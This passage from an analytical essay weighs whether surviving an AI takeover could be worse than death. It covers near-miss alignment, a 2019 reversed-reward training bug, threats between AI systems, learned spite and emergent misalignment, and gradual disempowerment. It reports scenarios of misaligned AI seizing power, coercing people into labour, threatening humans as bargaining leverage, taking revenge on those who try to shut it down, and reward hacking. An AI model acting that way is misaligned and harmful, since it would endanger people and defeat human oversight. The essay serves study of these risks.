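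A misaligned AI may need real people for a few purposes. An AI trained to seek human approval might need people to approve of it, and one that expected to meet other civilisations might keep people to use in trade. An AI could also want to study human psychology, but simulations would probably be more convenient than living subjects.

If people remained useful as workers, their lives might or might not be bad. Sotala and Gloor describe a scenario from Bostrom in which most minds are uploads that work constantly. Bostrom points out that anxious or unhappy minds could be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this optimism depends on economic pressure happening to favor wellbeing.

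Forced labour is most plausible just after a takeover, when an AI might still need people to run power stations and factories. It could then affect a large share of humanity, but only until the AI had enough robots to replace them. Suppose everyone worked for five years in conditions worth −2 QALYs a year. Each person would lose 10 QALYs, which is less than the 14 expected QALYs that a 1% chance of 1,400 good years would add.

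### Goals that nearly match human values

A near miss could last much longer. An AI whose goal was a slightly wrong version of human welfare would need people to exist to achieve it, so it might keep everyone alive for as long as its technology allowed. Sotala and Gloor, following Bostrom, call this flawed realisation, in which the AI's goal resembles what people value in many ways but contains a flaw that drastically changes the result.

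An AI could acquire such a flaw by learning values from the human record, which includes values that later generations reject. Sotala and Gloor give the example of some people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it could cause improper dreams, and who considered preventing those dreams more important than preventing pain. An AI that gave too much weight to a value of this kind could preserve it long after people would have abandoned it. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* argues that even successfully aligned AI systems could lock in society's moral mistakes by faithfully adopting its present values.

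But most flaws would not make life worse than death. The commenter with the example about stars guessed that if a few human-related goals survived in an AI that took over, the AI would nearly always create crude simulated humans who praised its work all day. The original people would be dead. Greenblatt mentions an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, which he counts as a kind of death. A person might object strongly to either outcome in advance, but neither involves a long life of suffering.

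For a near miss to be worse than death, the AI must understand people well enough to try to keep them alive roughly as they are, yet fail to learn that they want to avoid severe suffering. That failure would be strange, because few human values are as widely shared or as often expressed. It would be less strange for the AI to learn the value but rank it below another, as in the Victorian example. People must also be unable to correct the mistake, even though those affected would notice it.

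### A reward with its sign reversed

An AI could also get human values right and then pursue their exact opposite. A small version of this happened in 2019, when OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, to write in styles that people preferred. Human raters chose the best of four samples, and the model learned to produce text they would rate highly. A separate penalty kept it from drifting too far from natural language.

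OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language while being trained to get the lowest possible ratings. The raters' instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. OpenAI described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested letting every rater stop the process, as workers at Toyota can halt a production line by pulling a cord.

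The incident shows that one programming error can turn a system that has learned what people like into one that competently produces what they dislike. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a takeover, because the model's output was so bad that anyone who looked at it would have known something was wrong, and developers would not release such a system. The error would be dangerous if it happened after a powerful system was in control, or if the system could hide its goal during testing.

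Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, has proposed designing AI systems so that no small error could give survivors lives worse than death. If an AI tries to maximise a complete measure of human values, V, changing one sign makes it maximise −V. His main suggestion, as Sotala and Gloor describe it, is never to give an AI a full representation of human values. An early system could instead carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects that its operators had not approved. Reversing its goal might still kill everyone, but the system would lack the information needed to work out what people consider worse than death.

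Yudkowsky also considered adding a decoy to the goal, but concluded that the simplest version would fail. In that version, developers would make the AI treat some harmless event, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular code on it, as the worst possible outcome. If the sign of the goal then flipped, the AI would fill the universe with paper instead of suffering. However, the AI would realise that such paper was only likely to exist because its goal mentioned it, so it would remove the decoy from any successor it built. He thought it more promising for people who label training examples to give death and anything worse than death the same label, so that the AI never learns to tell them apart.

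He thinks it is possible to keep AI far from designs that could cause outcomes worse than death, because only a few specific goals would lead an AI to keep people alive in misery. Most simple goals would lead it to kill them. Keeping AI far from any design that could cause extinction would be much harder, since a system powerful enough to save the world is already close to one that could destroy it.

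The proposal is difficult to carry out with current language models because they learn from ordinary text what people value and fear. Developers could still try to keep this information out of a system's goals, but they cannot yet control those goals precisely.

### Whether partial success at alignment could make things worse

If near misses can be worse than death, making an AI's goals slightly closer to human values might do more harm than good. In an online discussion of this, one AI safety researcher compared alignment to throwing a dart. The bullseye is worth many points, but some other areas of the board score far below zero. Missing the board scores zero, because an AI with an unrelated goal would probably leave no people to suffer. Someone who would otherwise miss could therefore lose points by improving their aim just enough to hit the board.

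On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik compares the danger of a near miss to the Laffer curve from economics, on which tax revenue first rises and then falls as the tax rate increases. The danger might likewise rise with early progress on alignment and fall with later progress.

This table uses invented probabilities to show how that could happen. It assumes every survivor lives for 1,400 years. The last two columns give a person's expected welfare in QALYs.

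| Progress on alignment | Death | Bad near miss | Good survival | Severity ratio 1 | Severity ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0 | −126 |
| Some | 75% | 10% | 15% | 70 | −1,190 |
| Much | 17% | 3% | 80% | 1,078 | 700 |

At a severity ratio of 1, every improvement helps. At a ratio of 10, going from little progress to some makes a person's prospects much worse, even though it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than the chance of a bad one. In general, progress that makes bad near misses more likely still helps if the increase in the chance of good survival is greater than the severity ratio times the increase in the chance of a near miss.

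The researcher who described the dartboard did not think this was a reason to avoid alignment work. Everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they intend, and the obvious techniques would probably be enough to hit the board, so further work would mostly move the dart towards the bullseye. The researcher warned that this argument applied to one type of AI, and that other types might still end up with arbitrary goals, such as wanting everything they see to be white.

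Another participant doubted that bringing an AI's values closer to the intended ones helps, even when they are already fairly close. An AI that is more interested in conscious beings might create many more of them, and some might suffer or become targets in conflicts. This concern is about the total amount of suffering, so it matters less to someone asking only about their own prospects.

Evidence from language models somewhat supports the more optimistic view. Developers already train these models on human writing and judgements, and the models' measured preferences include people. If powerful systems inherit such goals, alignment research has already passed the stage at which progress first makes an AI's goals involve people. If they mostly pursue reward instead, partial progress could still be risky. Neither possibility shows that near misses are worse than failure on average, because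 that depends on both how often near misses are bad and how bad the worst ones are.

Some researchers want to make failures less harmful without completely solving alignment. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. They warn against using the reduction of suffering as the fallback, since other AI systems could then create suffering to pressure the AI. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a similar precaution for reinforcement learning. If flawed training would produce a reward-seeking AI anyway, developers could steer it towards a relatively harmless kind of reward-seeking, which may make long-term power-seeking less likely.

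### Threats and conflict between AI systems

Harming people can be useful in bargaining, but only against someone who cares about them. An AI that is indifferent to people has no reason to make concessions to protect them. Bargaining can therefore lead to this kind of harm only if there are at least two powerful parties, one that cares about people and another that is willing to hurt them. The first could be an aligned AI, a group of humans or a misaligned AI that has kept some concern for people.

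The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, thinks such threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cites the Cold War as a case in which strategic threats endangered civilisation.

A threat that succeeds need not hurt anyone, so the harm comes from threats that fail. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explains why even intelligent AI systems might not reach a deal to avoid this. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each takes a while to verify what the other has done. Both could commit themselves before discovering that their demands add up to 120%. Each could promise to back down if their demands conflicted, but then the other would have a reason to demand more.

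The proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The parties do not need to agree on what division is fair. They make the same demands as before but reduce the damage if bargaining fails.

One version uses a surrogate goal. Suppose AI A cares about people, and AI B threatens to harm them unless A hands over resources. A gives in four times out of ten. Before any bargaining starts, A commits to treating the deletion of a meaningless file as seriously as harm to people. B can now threaten the file with the same chance of success, and will do so if deleting it takes slightly less effort than harming people. When A refuses, B deletes the file and nobody gets hurt.

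Another version is an agreement to renegotiate. Each AI keeps its original strategy but adds a clause for cases where the strategies lead to conflict. It will then propose a less destructive outcome, and accept that outcome if the other AI proposes the same one. In the agenda's example, two AI systems demand 50% and 80% of the influence over a successor's values, and one would set off a doomsday device if they failed to agree. With the added clause, both would still try to take over, but neither would use the device.

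These arrangements could fail in several ways. Parties might demand more because they knew conflict would do less damage, so their opponents might refuse to take part. Surrogate goals may also work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A rule that seems safe could prevent this. If developers forbade an AI from changing its values without human approval and a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is left to ask.

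The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. It has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them. It plans to test models for commitments that would rule out these improvements and to share the results with AI companies.

Threats could be less dangerous for a person alive today than for the future as a whole. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI could create new minds to threaten, in far greater numbers than the present population. It would target existing people if its opponent cared about them in particular. Once a threat has failed, continuing to carry it out gains the AI little beyond a reputation for keeping its word, so the harm might be short. But the harm could last very long if the AI had committed itself to a policy it could not cancel.

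### Hostility and vengefulness learned in training

An AI that wanted to harm people as an end in itself would have reason to continue even when the harm served no other goal. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate the preferences of others, at least under some conditions. It may be directed at everyone, at members of one group, or at those who seem to have done something wrong. Few humans have a general wish to seriously harm others, but a wish to punish wrongdoers is common everywhere.

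Training could produce spite in several ways:

- A spiteful AI may get better deals because others believe it would accept heavy losses to hurt them.
- If developers keep whichever AI scores highest in a competition, harming rivals works as well as improving one's own score.
- An AI that imitates people may copy their habit of retaliating even when they gain nothing from it.
- A useful tendency to punish may grow out of proportion when the AI meets situations unlike those in training.

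To illustrate the last problem, suppose several AI systems learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. No AI betrays another during training, so none carries out the punishment, and training has no chance to correct it if it is too harsh.

There is some evidence of spite-like behaviour in current models. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes a game in which the language model Qwen-3-30B cooperated at first but, after its opponent made an aggressive move, gave up four points to reduce the opponent's score. Only points were at stake, and the model could have been imitating a familiar human reaction without any lasting wish to do harm.

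Emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it hostile more generally, seems more worrying. But researchers disagree about whether it gives a model anything like a hostile character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes much of the effect to a "toxic persona" inside the model. It also found that a little further training on harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even if the data was unrelated to alignment.

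Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of an evil persona. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, they found that answers tended to be more malicious the closer the question was to the harmful training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. They also found no general direction of misalignment that transferred from one model to another. If they are right, narrow bad training mostly teaches a model to behave badly in similar situations, which is very different from giving it a stable desire to make people suffer.

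*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trained models to have a particular character, then rewarded them for behaviour that conflicted with it. These rewards increased harmful actions in a test of AI agents, but extreme emergent misalignment did not exceed 0.5% after any training run. Models can evidently become more willing to do harmful things without becoming generally malicious.

Hostility would also have to take a specific form to make survival worse than death. An AI that wanted only to frustrate people's preferences could do so by killing them, since most people want to live. The AI would have to want people to suffer, or want revenge that killing them would not satisfy. Greenblatt thinks an AI would probably drop such specific preferences on reflection. If it kept them, general hostility could affect everyone for as long as the AI remained in control, while vengefulness might affect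 only people it blamed for something, such as trying to shut it down.

Macé and colleagues suggest judging AI systems by their absolute score instead of by whether they beat others, replacing zero-sum contests, and filtering spiteful behaviour out of human training data. They also suggest searching for situations that make the systems spiteful and penalising that behaviour. These changes would be most useful if alignment otherwise failed, but developers would then have the least influence over an AI's goals. Early changes could have lasting effects if motives formed early in training become final goals. Otherwise, developers would have to change what the whole training process rewards, and even then a deceptive AI might pursue some other goal.

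Reducing spite could also have a bad side effect, since rivals might make worse offers to an AI that seemed less likely to retaliate. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small and think that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. They are not confident that spite can be reduced in a misaligned AI.

People who control an obedient AI could also use it to be cruel, as Sotala and Gloor warn, but the cause would then be human misuse, not misalignment.

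### Gradual loss of human influence

Living conditions could also get worse without any AI seizing power or wishing anyone harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, wages have accounted for about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.

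If AI systems did nearly all the work, that need would disappear. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose to competitors that did not. A state that got most of its tax revenue from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that the damage past regimes and ideologies could do was limited, because too much of it would undermine the people they relied on. Institutions run by AI systems might not have that limit.

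In the milder version of this future, people lose influence but remain rich, with income from investments or the state. Their lives need not be worse than they are now. In the more severe version, AI systems compete with them for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. Some things could remain plentiful, such as entertainment and mood-lifting drugs. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

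The comparison with cattle could be misleading, because farmers feed cattle to sell them. In this scenario the economy no longer needs people, so nobody has a commercial reason to keep them alive in bad conditions. If necessities became unavailable, most people would die, and Kulveit and colleagues give extinction as a plausible result. Survivors' lives would be worse than death only if they had enough to stay alive but too little for a life worth living.

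Poverty alone often does not make a life worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of people living in slums in Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than wealthier people but more satisfied than an outsider might expect. Many of them valued their families, their work and their religion. But the study mostly measured how people judged their lives, and a person can judge their life satisfactory while often feeling bad. Other research they cite links feelings less to wealth than to needs such as autonomy and respect, which people would lose in a gradual disempowerment even if they lived comfortably.

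Another reply is that the process may not continue for long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. Voters and governments might intervene while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways of slowing the process but say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the pressure comes from competition between organisations.

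A gradual decline could affect nearly everyone, although people who owned land or shares would probably feel it later. It would probably not last as long for each person as a near miss could, since people who cannot afford necessities would not receive medicine that extends life by centuries. Thirty years at −0.5 QALYs a year comes to −15 QALYs.

These losses occur without a takeover, so they lower expected welfare in the futures without one and do not affect expected welfare given a takeover. The earlier examples assumed that everyone in the futures without a takeover would have 1,400 good years. If 30% of those futures brought a decline worth −15 QALYs instead, their average value would fall from 1,400 QALYs to about 976. Nearly all of that fall comes from the good years people would miss, and lives below welfare zero account for only 4.5 QALYs.

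## How bad the worst lives could be compared with the best

The loss of 0.5 QALYs a year in the last example was an assumption, and so was every severity ratio in the earlier examples. Estimates of how bad a very bad year is, relative to how good a good year is, range from below 1 to the hundreds of millions, and on some philosophical views no number is high enough. The lowest estimates come from interviews with members of the public, and the highest from people consulting their own intuitions. But the interviews limit how low a year can be rated, so they cannot disprove the high estimates.

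The severity ratio depends on how intense the suffering would be, which is a factual question, and on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering of that intensity, which is a value judgement. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* calls this exchange rate a person's normative goods-to-bads ratio, and separates it from predictions about how much good and bad the future will contain. People could still disagree about the exchange rate even if better measurement settled the predictions.

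### Time trade-off interviews

Health economists get quality weights by asking people to choose between lives of different lengths. In a time trade-off interview, the interviewer describes a state of poor health and offers either ten years in that state or a shorter time in full health. The interviewer then varies the shorter time until the person finds the two options equally good. Someone who considers six healthy years as good as ten years in the poor state gives that state a weight of 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6.

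This doesn't work for a state that the respondent considers worse than death, because nobody can choose to live for less than zero years. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested a method that gets round the problem by adding ten healthy years to both options. The respondent now chooses between ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state, and a healthy life of up to ten years with nothing after it. If the options seem equally good when the healthy life lasts x years, the weight is

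(x − 10) ÷ 10.

A respondent who would settle for four healthy years to avoid the bad state gives it a value of −0.6. One who would give up all ten gives it −1, the lowest possible value. The limit is −1 only because the method pairs ten healthy years with ten bad ones. An earlier study paired ten healthy years with five bad ones, which moved the limit to −2, and 11% of respondents valued one severe state below −1. When Janssen and colleagues asked 121 people about the same state, with the limit at −1, the average was −0.104, but many of the answers clustered at 0 and at −1. Some of the people who answered −1 would probably have gone lower if lower values had been possible.

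An older method set hardly any limit on how negative a weight could be. Respondents chose between dying at once and living 10 − x years in the bad state followed by x healthy years, which gives a weight of −x ÷ (10 − x). As Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) explain in *Time trade-off*, the lowest possible weight depends on the smallest unit of time that respondents can trade. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* describes a study that used steps of three months. A respondent could demand 9.75 healthy years to make up for three months in the bad state, which gives a weight of −39. The researchers then followed common practice and rescaled the negative scores, which turned −39 into −0.975. With steps of one day, the lowest raw score would have been about −3,650, which rescales to almost exactly −1, so severity ratios of 39 and 3,650 look practically the same after rescaling.

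Most published weights use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A value set gives a weight to every combination of answers. The lowest weights in several of them are:

| Value set | Lowest weight |
|---|---|
| UK, three answer levels (1990s) | −0.594 |
| England, five levels (2017) | −0.285 |
| UK, five levels (interviews in 2023) | −0.567 |
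| Iran, three levels (2013) | −0.113 |
| Iran, five levels (2022) | −1.19 |

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues) gives the newest British figure, based on interviews with 1,200 adults. In the English set from *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017), only 5.1% of health states were worse than death, compared with over a third in the set from the 1990s. NICE did not recommend using the English set, because reviewers doubted the quality of its data. The Iranian figures, from *Psychometric properties of the EQ-5D-5L compared with EQ-5D-3L in cancer patients*, differ by a factor of ten. No interview answer could be as low as −1.19, so that weight must come from the statistical model, which also used people's choices between pairs of health states.

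If a good year is worth 1 QALY, these weights give severity ratios of about 0.1 to 1.2. With the newest UK figure, a person's expected welfare would be negative only if worse-than-death survival were more than about 1.8 times as likely as good survival.

The weight for the worst lives could exceed 1.2, because the existing weights are averages that include respondents who thought the state better than death, and the states are those of ordinary illness. *Censoring Time Trade-off Values at 0 Versus at −1* also cites a finding that the negative answers were barely associated with the severity of the health state, so they contain little information. Finally, the method assumes that a year in a given state is equally bad however long the state lasts. Attema and colleagues note that some states are tolerable for a while and then become worse than death, so a weight from a ten-year scenario could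 greatly understate how bad a life of 1,400 years would be.

Life satisfaction surveys have even less room for very bad lives. In a pilot by the Happier Lives Institute, the average point of indifference was 1.3 out of 10. If welfare is zero at that point, the lowest answer is 1.3 points below zero and the highest is 8.7 points above it, so the scale cannot show the worst life to be more than about 15% as bad as the best life is good.

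### How much happiness people ask for in return

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people where every experience was either extremely good or extremely bad. Some participants were told that each person was either always happy or always suffering, and said what share of people had to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The others were told that everyone had both kinds of experience, and said what share of the time had to be happy. Both groups gave an average of about 75%, or three parts happiness to one part suffering.

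The question about time comes close to measuring the severity ratio, because it balances good and bad within a single life. A ratio of 3 could mean that people think extreme suffering is more intense than extreme happiness, or that they give suffering more weight even at the same intensity. To separate these explanations, Caviola and colleagues told 278 other participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equally intense, and that the people experiencing them would consider an hour of each neutral overall. The average share fell to about 60%, a ratio of 1.5, and the most common answer was 51%.

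So some of the extra weight remained when the intensities were equal. But that weight reflected a judgement about imaginary people who, according to the instructions, did not share it. A person's own view of the trade seems more relevant to their expected welfare, and the imaginary people's view would put the ratio at 1.

A further experiment, with 356 people, is a reason to distrust all these numbers. Participants saw a scale on which 100 was the best experience imaginable, −100 was the worst, and 1 and −1 were very mild. The last column below shows the answers they would have given if they had added up the points, counting "extreme" as 100 and "mild" as 1.

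| Happiness | Suffering | Average share of happy people required | Share implied by adding points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 50% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1% |

The answers moved in the right direction but by far too little. Even when the happiness was supposed to be 100 times as intense as the suffering, people still wanted a clear majority to be happy. They may have been expressing a feeling that most people in a good world are happy, rather than calculating how much happiness would outweigh the suffering.

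Percentages also make high ratios hard to see. Someone whose ratio was a million would have to answer 99.9999%. If half the participants answered 51% and the other half 99%, the average would be 75%, which corresponds to a ratio of 3, even though half of them would have a ratio of 99.

Caviola and colleagues also found that people thought adding one extremely happy person to a world was about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in this result because he expected such judgements to depend strongly on the options people were comparing.

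People require much higher ratios of pleasure to pain when they are asked to accept suffering. In a pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and nobody would have changed their mind for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to several people for a minute each, all but one participant thought no number of people would be enough. Some of this reluctance is probably about harming one person to benefit others, rather than about how bad the pain is.

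A survey by Brian Tomasik avoided that problem by giving the suffering and the happiness to the same person. It asked 99 people how many extra happy years they would want in return for one minute of extreme suffering. About 45% answered that no number of years would be enough, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. Even someone who would require only ten happy years has a severity ratio of about 5 million.

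One participant in an online discussion of s-risks gave a still higher figure. They would accept one second of extreme suffering for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 1 to 300 million, but they added that the ratio was "highly unstable" when the scenario changed. Another participant doubted such numbers. They would refuse an even chance of the best or the worst future, but might accept a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst. Someone who would barely be willing to take that bet has a severity ratio of 9.

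These two people were considering much the same outcomes, but their answers differ by a factor of more than 30 million. One explanation is that a second or a minute of agony is easy to picture, while the tenth extra year of happiness feels much like the first. People are often insensitive to quantity. Caviola and colleagues cite a study in which participants would pay roughly the same to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000. Such insensitivity would make people ask for too many happy years. But most people have never felt the worst possible pain, and those who have might refuse a trade that others would accept.

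### Whether pain can be more intense than pleasure

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argues that human experience is a poor guide to how good a life could be. An animal that dies from an injury loses all its future offspring, while a single mating adds only a few. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the pain of the injury stronger than the pleasure of mating. Someone designing a new kind of mind would not have to copy this imbalance.

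Shulman imagines computers that use energy as efficiently as possible to produce pleasure, and others that do the same for pain. By default, he expects the same energy to produce equal amounts of each, because pleasure and pain seem to need similar connections to memory, decisions and conscious reflection. He treats how to weigh them morally as a separate question, but suspects that people who had felt both the worst pain and the far greater pleasures of a redesigned mind would be less inclined to give pain extra weight.

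In the comments on the post, Gwern objected that many more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful mental states might also outnumber pleasant ones. He added that stimulating a nerve is enough to cause terrible pain, whereas pleasure is hard to produce. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage because damage is easy to detect at a particular point in the body, and that an artificial mind would not need this link. Gwern answered that a mind that cares about the outside world and knows the truth about it can be satisfied only if the world is in good order, which is much harder to arrange than disorder.

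That answer is somewhat persuasive for human welfare. If a good life requires real friendships and achievements as well as pleasant feelings, changing someone's brain is not enough to provide it. But the difficulty of bringing about good lives affects the probability of good survival more than it affects the value of a good year once someone has it.

Knutsson (2017) accepts that some beings could feel more pleasure and more pain than humans can, but disputes that the two are equally efficient to produce. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the greater pleasure is possible at all. If people act mainly to relieve needs and desires, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment, and redesigning a mind could not add any. If the same were true of welfare as a whole, good survival would be worth at most zero, and any chance of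 bad survival would make expected welfare negative. But by the same reasoning, any chance of an ordinary painful illness would make expected welfare negative in a world without AI, and few people think of their own lives this way.

Even if Shulman is right about computers, equal limits for pleasure and pain in those new minds would change the severity ratio for a person alive today only if that person's own mind changed. This could plausibly happen in a good future, where people might choose to become capable of greater happiness. If that made good years ten times better and left bad years unchanged, a severity ratio of 10 would fall to 1. A person whom an AI merely neglected would still have an ordinary human brain, with an ordinary limit on suffering. But a hostile AI could raise that limit in its victims, and then the ratio might not fall.

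Experiences may also vary in intensity far more than people usually assume. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, propose that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that people feel very intense ones often enough to matter for policy. They asked 97 people to compare the most intense experience they could remember with the second most intense. After they excluded unclear answers, the median ratio was 2 for both pain and pleasure. They reason that if each step up from the mildest experience doubled the intensity, between six and seven steps would reach a factor of 100.

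This is weak evidence, because the survey compared only each person's top two experiences. Nobody knows how many similar gaps lie below those two, or whether they are equally large. But Gómez-Emilsson and Percy found that over 85% of people described a larger gap between their two experiences than their scores on a 0–10 scale implied, which supports the suspicion that ordinary scales understate the differences between the most intense experiences.

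The survey found the same median for pleasure as for pain, so a wide range of intensities doesn't by itself make the severity ratio high. The ratio would be high if good survivors had mostly mild pleasures and bad survivors had intense pain. Tomasik's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* claims that for most people, no single happy event would be worth enduring the worst suffering for the same number of minutes.

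These comparisons are between moments, whereas the severity ratio compares whole years. Suppose a person spent 1% of the year, or three to four days, in pain 100 times as intense as an ordinary good experience, and the rest of the year in a neutral state. The severity ratio would be only 1. If the pain lasted half the year, the ratio would be 50. Estimates of peak intensity are therefore little help in estimating the ratio without an estimate of how much of the time the person would be suffering.

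### Suffering that no happiness could outweigh

All these estimates assume that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, which some philosophers reject. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, several writers hold that the most extreme suffering matters more than anything else, a view that still allows happiness to outweigh milder suffering.

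Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives an argument for a view of this kind, called lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. On this view, a life can contain suffering so deep that no amount of wellbeing in other people's lives can counterbalance it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some group of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly worse than nothing.
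2. Adding a group of good lives to the world, however large, makes the world worse if enough slightly bad lives come with it.
3. The terrible lives are worse than those slightly bad lives, however many there are, so putting the terrible lives in their place makes the addition worse still.
4. Adding the terrible lives therefore makes the world worse, however many good lives come with them.

Anyone who simply adds up welfare will reject the first premise, because enough slightly bad lives add up to a larger total loss than any fixed number of terrible ones. But they must then accept that a vast number of people whose lives fall just short of being worth living is worse than a large population in agony. Mogensen sets out what people would have to accept if they rejected the conclusion, without claiming that it is true.

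The most common objection to such views uses a chain of small steps. Replacing terrible suffering with suffering that is very slightly less intense but lasts a thousand times as long seems to make things worse. After enough of these steps, only mild discomfort remains, lasting an enormous time. If every step makes things worse, this discomfort is worse than the original suffering. Since enough happiness can outweigh the discomfort, it must be able to outweigh the terrible suffering too. Defenders of a threshold have to say that somewhere in the chain, a tiny difference in intensity matters more than any difference in duration.

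Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexicality* replies that most people already accept one threshold like this. A slightly bad experience differs only slightly from a neutral one, yet no number of neutral experiences is as bad. A similar break could exist between mildly bad and intensely bad states. The reply shows only that such a break is possible. A break at zero is natural because neutral experiences have no badness to add up, whereas mild pain does.

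Mogensen's conclusion is about whether some people's happiness can outweigh other people's suffering, so someone could accept it and still think that enough happiness would make up for suffering in their own life. For the threshold to make a person's expected welfare negative, it would have to apply to trade-offs between that person's own possible outcomes. If it did, any chance of crossing it, however small, would be enough to make their expected welfare negative, although whether such tiny probabilities should matter so much is a question for decision theory.

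This view would make nearly everyone's expected welfare negative even in a world without AI, because people already face some chance of extreme suffering from disease, accidents and violence. The question would then be whether AI makes such suffering more or less likely. An AI that cured the most painful diseases could improve a person's prospects on this view, even if it also brought a small new risk.

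### What the ratios imply

If a person has a 50% chance of surviving with a good life, and all survivors live equally long, their expected welfare is zero when their chance of surviving with a life worse than death is 50% divided by the severity ratio. The severity ratio is how many times as bad the bad life is as the good life is good.

| Severity ratio | Where the number comes from | Chance of worse-than-death survival at which the sum is zero |
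|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | UK interviews about severe illness | None, since it would have to be 88% |
| 3 | US survey about extreme experiences | 17% |
| 10 | Assumption in earlier examples | 5% |
| 39 | Lowest raw score possible in the Canadian interviews | 1.3% |
| 5 million | One minute of suffering for ten happy years | About 1 in 10 million |
| 300 million | One forum participant's intuition | Under 2 in a billion |
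| No finite number | Views with a threshold | Any chance at all |

Only the ratios of 0.57 and 3 are averages of answers from a substantial number of people. The ratio of 39 comes from the design of an interview, and the two figures in the millions come from imagined bargains. Tomasik's survey suggests that many people would refuse even the bargain behind the 5 million figure, but answers to a questionnaire are still intuitions. None of the data concerns people who have lived through anything like the worst outcomes.

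The interviews are most informative about survivors neglected by an AI, since their lives might resemble life with severe illness or poverty. For them, a ratio near 1 is a reasonable starting point. An AI that deliberately kept people in extreme suffering could produce a much higher ratio, and neither the interviews nor the surveys can show how high it could be.

If good and bad lives last equally long, Gooen's odds of good and bad survival make expected welfare negative at any severity ratio above about 1.6. Expected welfare is therefore positive with the ratio from the UK interviews and negative with the ratio from the American survey, the two ratios that are based on data.

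## Rare extremes, long lifespans and the use of expected value

Two people who agree on every probability and on the severity ratio can still disagree about whether a future with advanced AI has positive value for them. They may disagree about how much a year in the distant future matters compared with next year, whether a one-in-a-billion chance deserves any attention, and how strongly to avoid risk.

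### Very long lives and time discounting

Time discounting means giving a year less weight the further away it is. Gooen expected his model to produce a very large total, since a survivor might live for a very long time, but discounting cut the total to about 420 QALYs. A commenter thought it overconfident to be certain that people should discount at all. Gooen then allowed at least a 1% chance that a rational, selfish person would accept a discount rate of 10⁻¹³ or lower, which is almost no discounting, and the total rose to about 100 million QALYs.

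That is about 240,000 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance. The larger figure is no better evidence that expected welfare is positive, because removing the discount magnifies bad lives as well as good ones. With inputs from the negative end of Gooen's original range, the same change would have made the total hugely negative.

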